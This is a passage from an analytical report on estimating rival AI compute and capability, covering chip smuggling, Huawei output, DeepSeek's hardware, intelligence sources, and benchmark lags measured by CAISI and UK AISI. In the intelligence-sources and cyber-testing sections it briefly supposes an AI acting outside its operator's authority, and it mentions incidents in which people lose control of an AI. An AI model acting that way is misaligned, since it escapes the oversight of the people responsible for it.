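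Analysts can also check a chip count against the supply of components. If a company supposedly made a million chips in a year but could have obtained memory for only half a million, either the count is wrong or the company had a stockpile of memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of this kind for logic, memory and packaging.

### Why the remainder is not a hidden cluster

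Nobody has yet assigned most of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. Epoch knows roughly what Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold in China but hasn't worked out which Chinese companies bought it. Outside China, the owners probably include dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, and firms such as Tesla that buy chips for their own use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research could trace much of this compute, leaving about a million H100-equivalents with no known owner. That is their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster could be that large only if one owner had obtained all of the untraced compute.

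The remainder is therefore almost no evidence of a hidden cluster. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would account for about 2 per cent of it, so the remainder would look much the same with or without the site, and the likelihood ratio is close to one.

Subtraction also magnifies errors. If true production were 5 per cent higher, at 21.2 million, and the traced amount stayed the same, the remainder would rise by 22 per cent to 5.5 million. Part of this error would probably cancel, because Epoch calculates most companies' holdings as shares of Nvidia's sales and would have underestimated both. An error in the shares themselves would remain, and one percentage point of world compute is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of that secret site.

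Many chips are also in warehouses or half-built data centres. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, depending on how long installation takes. Companies had bought roughly 4 to 8 million more that were not yet running. This gap is at least about as large as the whole remainder, and possibly nearly twice as large. It would exist even if nobody were hiding anything.

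The limit can also be too low, because a government could run a covert project on chips that belong to a well-known company. An analyst looking for a covert Chinese project shouldn't exclude the 1.12 million chips attributed to China either, since the sales records don't show where they went.

### How much compute China can use

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, tried to count every source of compute available to Chinese developers. Its total is two and a half times Epoch's figure for China:

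| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented foreign cloud capacity | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The extra compute affects different parts of the subtraction. Epoch assumes that smugglers did not get their chips from Nvidia's largest customers, so the smuggled chips would be in the 3.36 million that belongs to "other" owners. Rented capacity can be in the 15.7 million that counts as traced. ChinaTalk's biggest uncertainty about rented capacity is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle, and ownership records would list Oracle's chips under Oracle whoever was using them. About 200,000 H100-equivalents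 from smaller Chinese makers aren't in the 20.2 million, because Epoch's dataset covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too confident, because the chips in a training cluster need fast connections to one another but not to the developers in China.

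A companion article by Nick Corvino instead estimated China's compute from how much its models require, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two authors worked independently and compared results only at the end. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but one estimate alone ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the two medians could match by luck. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

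Counting known clusters gives a minimum. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on China as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. The supply count is more useful to an analyst who wants to know how much computing power a rival might have, even though its range is wide.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. This is the median estimate, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

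One estimate starts with allegations, in indictments and news reports, that smugglers diverted chips from legitimate supply chains or that a company could not account for chips it had imported. The chips involved total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 per cent of them come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and reporters detected about a quarter of smuggled chips, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The result depends heavily on this rate. If they had found 250,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 2.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 310,000 at 80 per cent.

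The other method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch estimates 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the allegations.

CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 is also well inside Epoch's interval. But the three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch modelled its seller calculation on CNAS's. ChinaTalk also raised its estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000, because of the Supermicro allegations alone.

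The same subtraction that is done worldwide can be done for a single company, Megaspeed. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not check. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

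Customs records provide a check independent of journalists and prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but two countries' records can also differ when goods pass through a third. Some of these servers may be the ones in the indictments, so adding the customs gap to the amount in the indictments could count them twice.

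Customs data also give a rough check on the total. Epoch used them to estimate that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million bought through official channels gives China about 9 per cent of the 20.2 million. The two calculations cover different periods and chips, so the match is only approximate.

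There is now little doubt that chips are smuggled. A plea agreement supports a figure of 1,776 H100s in one case, and C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The total is still disputed because confirmed cases account for only a small part of it.

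### Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that Huawei would be able to make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Other estimates are much higher. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relayed a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025 of the 910C alone. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, counted about 600,000 of the older 910B and 650,000 of the 910C since the beginning of 2024. If those data end with 2025, as Epoch's ownership figures do, Kessler could be right only if Huawei delivered more than a million chips in 2024.

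Some estimates may count chips while others count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each 910C contains two dies, so 300,000 chips contain 600,000 dies. Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That is nearly three times the number of 910Cs planned, but those 600,000 chips would use 1.2 million of the dies.

Kessler was also talking about production capacity, whereas Huawei could assemble chips from stockpiled dies. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei to use up its remaining dies from TSMC within nine months. Chips made from those dies would count towards Huawei's sales but not towards China's production capacity. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC silicon inside the 910C. This physical evidence confirms where some of the dies came from, but it can't establish how many such chips Huawei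 shipped.

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, to have enough capacity for the dies Huawei needs in 2026, but Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the key bottleneck. If Epoch AI is right, counting dies would overestimate the number of finished chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would not yield finished chips until January 2027.

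Huawei's revenue would be a useful check if its prices were public. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. That would be 600,000 chips at $20,000 each, or 1.2 million at $10,000.

The dispute matters a good deal to an estimate of China's own supply. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, 200,000 Ascends would be equivalent to 67,000 H100s if they were all 910Bs and 154,000 if they were all 910Cs, while 600,000 910Cs would be equivalent to about 460,000. The dispute matters much less to a comparison with the United States, because Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

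### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own total. On 21 April 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, said that China's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The statement didn't give the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. A chip can do more calculations a second at lower precision, so the total can't be compared with others unless the precision is known. CGTN (2026) reported that it was 16-bit.

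| Treatment of the 1,882 exaflops | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide by an H100's 16-bit peak, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 million H100-equivalents |
| Divide by its 8-bit peak, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵, by mistake | 0.95 million H100-equivalents |
| Convert to the more demanding standard of the Top500 list | 120 to 230 exaflops |

The last conversion is from The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The figure of 6,000 comes from comparing the official total with the Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of individual supercomputers. Using the same numerical precision for both would reduce the ratio to roughly 400 to 700. Even the lower ratio doesn't measure hidden compute, because the Top500 isn't designed to measure a country's AI data centres and China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines.

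The correct conversion, 1.9 million, is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply, excluding rented foreign capacity. This match isn't strong confirmation, because officials haven't explained which chips they count or whether they include smuggled ones.

The growth rate is harder to explain. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts the official total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A rise to 1.88 million by March would mean that China added about 295,000 H100-equivalents in three months, well over half of what Huawei's planned 910C output for all of 2026 would provide. Other suppliers may have supplied the rest, or the government may have begun counting data centres it had previously left out. The government's national monitoring platform had connected only 1.37 million of the 1.88 million petaflops by March.

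### DeepSeek's hardware

The dispute over DeepSeek's chips began with a cost figure. In the technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, the company said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until October 2023. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in the report that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of the company's whole effort.

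Outside estimates of DeepSeek's hardware were far larger. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which export controls barred from China. SemiAnalysis soon also estimated about 50,000 chips, but as a mix of about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and H20s. It estimated that the servers cost more than $1 billion. If the other 30,000 chips were all H20s, the fleet would equal about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang's figure implies.

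Neither estimate contradicts DeepSeek's report. A company with 50,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them and use the rest for experiments, customers or other models. The $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for one training run, and the billion-dollar figure is the price of equipment that would last for years.

The main disagreement is over whether DeepSeek used H100s. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek appeared to rely on tens of thousands of chips that the United States restricts. An analyst would need to check how much of that claim came from existing outside estimates before treating it as new evidence. In June a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s, but did not publish the evidence. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired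 H800s, not H100s. Nvidia is well placed to know what it sold, but it may not know where a reseller's chips ended up.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training that turned V3 into its reasoning model, R1, at $294,000 on 512 H800s. It also acknowledged owning A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which it had used in early experiments. Its account therefore confirms that it had both A100s and H800s, but doesn't give its total number of chips or resolve the claim about H100s.

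Production records are also too coarse to confirm or rule out a fleet of 10,000 H100s, which would be about 0.05 per cent of the compute in Epoch's worldwide count and about 1.5 per cent of its median estimate for smuggled compute. An agency would need purchase records, an inspection, or a source who had seen the servers.

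## Human sources, intercepted communications and publication patterns

A source who had seen DeepSeek's servers could say whether they contained H100s, and might also know how the company trains its models, what its unreleased models can do and what its leaders plan to do with them. An outside agency can learn these things mainly from insiders or from their intercepted communications.

Training methods matter because a better method raises capability without new buildings or chips. If a developer with 100,000 H100s halved the computation a model needs, it could train a model that would previously have taken 200,000, without changing its buildings, power use or purchase records.

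Finding such a method can take very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by Barnett that about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s fit in one server and draw less than a thousandth of the 10 MW at which satellite searches start to become difficult. Running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, they would do 10²¹ operations in under four days.

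The other half of the innovations took more computing power. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A developer therefore probably has to test its best ideas on a cluster large enough for outsiders to notice, though they still couldn't tell what it was testing.

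Internal test results and plans are just as hard to observe from outside. Until a developer gives outsiders access to a model, the developer's own tests are the most direct evidence of what the model can do. If the developer's leaders decide to move half their chips from serving customers to training, the decision will appear in messages and minutes long before outsiders can see any effect.

### What proposals for detecting covert projects expect from people

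Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how governments could enforce an international ban on some kinds of AI research. He lists 28 mechanisms: eight aimed at covert projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Nearly all of the first eight depend on somebody talking or leaving a written record. They include whistleblowing, interviews, search warrants, sting operations and ordinary intelligence gathering.

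Scher informally ranks whistleblowers first. He suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports fraud to the commission can remain under the protection of American law, but an engineer who exposes their own government's secret project may have to leave the country, so asylum could matter more than the money.

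The chance that somebody talks rises quickly with the number of people who know. In an invented example, if each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be about 39 per cent with 50 people and over 99 per cent with 500. If the chance per person were only 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report with 500 people would be about 39 per cent. Assuming independence tends to overstate these chances, since a covert project would choose its staff for loyalty and tell most of them little.

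*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and his colleagues think the three that use people could be ready soonest, because they need no new technology, but say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. They also describe the six layers as largely independent, which is doubtful for whistleblowing and interviews, because employees loyal enough not to report a project would probably also lie about it to an inspector.

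Lie detectors wouldn't solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) reports that a newer system, which uses AI to analyse faces, told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory. He expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 per cent, if inspectors screened 30,000 researchers and 30 of them were lying about a covert project, it would flag about 29 liars and 600 honest people.

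An agency could also follow researchers' careers. Scher estimates that anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of people are relevant to frontier AI, depending on who is included, and considers tens of thousands reasonable. He suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals. One specialist leaving a well-known laboratory without naming a new employer is weak evidence, since that person might be starting a company or taking a year off. If thirty specialists in one field did so within a few months and moved to the same city, that would be much harder to explain innocently.

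This approach will get weaker as AI systems take over more of the research, because projects that need fewer people have fewer careers to track and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher points out that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections. An AI acting outside its operator's authority may have no human accomplices. The most useful sources would then be the operator's staff, particularly if the operator had decided not to report the incident.

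Most of these measures also need the other side's consent. Even with an agreement, governments may not use the powers it gives them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state, but none ever has. Without an agreement, an agency has to rely mostly on its own spies, intercepts and open sources.

### Two prosecutions

Public evidence about what insiders can access comes mainly from criminal cases. The most recent is the OpenAI case that Clayton cited. US prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, hid a recorder in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. The company found it two days later, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. People used the room to discuss technical research, product plans and business strategy, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Prosecutors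 say one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI.

According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI said it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights (a model's parameters), source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, the recordings could still have revealed what the company's leaders thought of their models and what they planned to do next. Prosecutors also say he used an internal search tool to look up OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. An employee's ordinary access may therefore reveal a lot about a company's dealings with governments.

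Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In an October filing, prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative. They left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyers replied that he was seeking American citizenship and had a naturalisation interview in November.

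The case for espionage had weakened by then. Hindustan Times reported that prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a narrower claim from the defence motion, that prosecutors had found "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or foreign agency. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse granted release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." A prosecutor said at the same hearing that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material, which would not by itself prove that he stole it.

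The next day, prosecutors asked a court to revoke his release, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. A judge was due to hear the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

In an earlier case, in March 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with four counts of stealing trade secrets. They alleged that he copied more than 500 files about the "building blocks" of Google's AI infrastructure to personal accounts between May 2022 and May 2023, and that he secretly worked for rival companies in China, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. Such files might help a rival estimate how efficiently Google uses its chips, which satellite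 images can't show. They would be less useful for judging what Google's leaders intended, and they would go out of date as the company replaced its systems.

Both cases involve American companies and people whom investigators caught, so they are poor evidence of how often such collection succeeds or how much American agencies know about Chinese laboratories.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

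An outsider can sometimes learn about a secret project from what its scientists stop publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. They reported it in an American journal and got almost no response. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. Papers on nuclear fission had disappeared, and so had the names of leading physicists who used to write them. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

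The silence was good evidence because it would otherwise have been very unlikely. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and physicists had been racing to publish on it. Many of them had moved to other war work such as radar, which could explain some of the missing names, but it less convincingly explained why the whole subject had disappeared.

Flyorov was right, but he could not tell from the silence alone how far the Americans had got. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, more than a year before President Roosevelt approved a major effort to develop a bomb. A reader who drew the same conclusion in the first months of the silence would have been wrong about the project, although right that the physicists saw a military use for their work. Stalin's government also had reports from its spies about British bomb research, so it didn't depend on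 Flyorov's inference.

The leading American AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Their silence is about as likely with a secret government project as without one, so it is weak evidence either way. A change in behaviour would be more informative. For instance, DeepSeek published a detailed report on how it trained V3, and analysts would notice if it stopped publishing such reports. They would have more reason for suspicion if specialists at several laboratories stopped writing about one technique at the same time but kept publishing on others. Even then, the technique might have become valuable enough to keep from competitors.

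Companies could also create a useful signal by publishing the same measurement regularly. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has released perplexity figures for its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves. If a company published this figure for every model and then withheld one, outsiders would know when something had changed, but not whether the result was embarrassingly bad or too good to reveal.

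An international ban would make silence much less informative, because researchers who obeyed the law would stop publishing along with those who had joined a covert project. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He suggests monitoring public research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear literature, but mainly to catch people who break the rules openly.

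### Why inside information can mislead

A source may have good access and still give a false account. Someone who fears AI might exaggerate a laboratory's progress to make a government act, and someone selling information has a reason to make it sound important. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, says many potential sources are conflicted about their work on AI. He also says existing sources may invent reports because they have lost access, fear the agency will drop them, want more money, or are working for the other side. The Iraqi informant "Curveball" is the best-known recent fabricator.

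The speakers in an intercepted conversation may themselves be misinformed. For example, the head of a state laboratory might falsely tell a minister that its new model matches the best American one, to protect next year's budget. If the minister believes this and repeats it to a colleague by phone, a foreign agency that intercepts the call will have a genuine recording of a sincere speaker making a false claim. The agency would need the test results, or someone who had helped run the tests, to find out that the claim was false.

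A government that suspects a rival is listening can also plant information. It might exaggerate its AI's capabilities to deter an attack, or play them down so that the rival sees no need for one. Planted reports that agree with what analysts already believe are especially dangerous, because analysts are less likely to check them.

Several reports can also come from one source without looking alike. Suppose an engineer tells a journalist about a breakthrough and also tells a friend, who passes it to an intelligence officer. An employee of another company then reads the journalist's article and discusses it in an email that the agency intercepts. The agency has a press report, a human source and an intercept, but all three rest on the engineer's claim. To discover this, analysts have to find out how each source knows, which can be difficult when the reports come from different agencies, because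 agencies conceal their sources even from allies.

The OpenAI case shows how easily this happens in public. In October the attorney general, the FBI director and the Director of National Intelligence all linked the alleged recording to the contest over superintelligence or to national security. As far as the public record shows, all three were describing the same investigation, so their statements should have counted as one piece of evidence.

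Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important. He expects it to flood agencies with disinformation and to make technical collection cheap enough for many more states to use. But a case officer can test a source's reliability over several years and use that source to check what an intercept or image seems to show. He adds that human sources would give an agency an advantage over rivals with access to the same technical data.

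His argument is strongest for sources an agency already knows well. He acknowledges that AI also helps fabricators, who can use a language model to invent plausible reports and a convincing background, or to forge documents and photographs that once required an intelligence service's help. An agency should therefore be more suspicious of new volunteers. It may also find good sources harder to meet, because AI lets security services search camera footage for signs of espionage. Human sources could become more valuable on average because the alternatives get worse, even if their reports become no more accurate.

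Case officers also have to recognise useful information about AI when they hear it. Mulligan thinks many would miss it because the subject is technical and changes quickly, so he wants all of them to have basic training. He lists topics they should listen for, including the performance of frontier models, evasion of export controls, and incidents in which people lose control of an AI.

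## Tests of models that outsiders can use

An agency can find out what a company's released models can do without a source inside the company. Many leading Chinese developers publish *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download and run. An agency can give these models and its own country's models the same tasks and compare the results. Such tests come closer to measuring capability directly than any other evidence about a rival's AI.

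Testers usually measure how far a Chinese model lags by finding the earlier American model it matches and counting the months between the two releases. In 2026 this method put one Chinese model two months behind on some tests and eight months behind on others.

### From scores to months

The model was DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Department of Commerce, tested it in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure that nothing was misconfigured. It then used nine *benchmarks*, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are five of them:

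| Benchmark | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

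CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each AI as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and:

probability that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

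Finally, CAISI plots abilities against release dates and fits one line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro is roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months earlier.

A single ability score doesn't show how a model's results differ between subjects. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but lost badly to it on PortBench, so their overall scores depend on how much each subject counts. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, which is reasonable but arbitrary. An agency that cares mainly about cyberattacks should look only at the cyber results.

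The two-month figure comes from benchmarks DeepSeek chose itself, on which V4 Pro is about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't pick the unflattering ones afterwards. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the answer. When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI's result is consistent with other evidence. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because outside hosting companies run the open models badly. CAISI avoids this problem by running them itself.

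### Why the 2026 estimates differ

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares open and closed models on cyber skills only. It uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other is a set of simulated computer networks that the model has to attack without help. The best-documented of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

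GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched American models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the simulated networks. UK AISI based its headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these two results, having measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The headline estimate slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, an American model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

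CAISI reached similar figures for the same Z.ai model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6, from February, in cyber skills and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. CAISI's most recent estimate, from September, puts the successor, GLM-5.3, about four months behind on cyber tasks, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

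On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models from any country were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026.

| Tester | Model | Tasks | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields | About 6 |
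| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Many fields | 4 on average |

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. Long tasks tend to produce longer lags than short ones, as the two British results for GLM-5.2 show. However, UK AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

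The choice of model also matters. The leading Chinese developer keeps changing, and a tester who picks a model that no longer leads will overestimate how far China lags. CAISI rated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the best the following spring. By July, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model from any country.

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of a model. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' results and says it probably underestimates those models slightly. CAISI switches off the outer safeguards on American models that would block some cyber tasks, so it compares Chinese models with versions of American models that the public can't use.

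Both institutes limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, but a real attacker can try again. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished the course in one attempt out of ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. However, the simulated network has no defenders, and in a real network the early failures might alert them.

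The same limit applies when an AI is acting outside its operator's authority and the operator tests a copy of it. The result is only a guide to what the AI could do with a budget and tools similar to those used in the test.

Lags also change between releases. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks when it came out in June, and six months behind when its successor appeared in August. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on one general index because American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An estimate made on the day of a Chinese release will nearly always look better for China than one made a month earlier.

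Even a correct lag can mislead readers about the gap in capability. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released some eight months apart. Both figures can be right, because the lag depends on when closed models reached the open model's present level, while the points measure how much they have improved since. If closed models have recently made a big jump, an open model can be a few months behind and still much weaker.

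### Copying from a stronger model

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object to having their models distilled by competitors.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing Chinese developers of "malicious" and targeted distillation of advanced American models, The Korea Times reported. Two months later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cited federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs, and attributed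 much of China's "apparent progress" to this practice.

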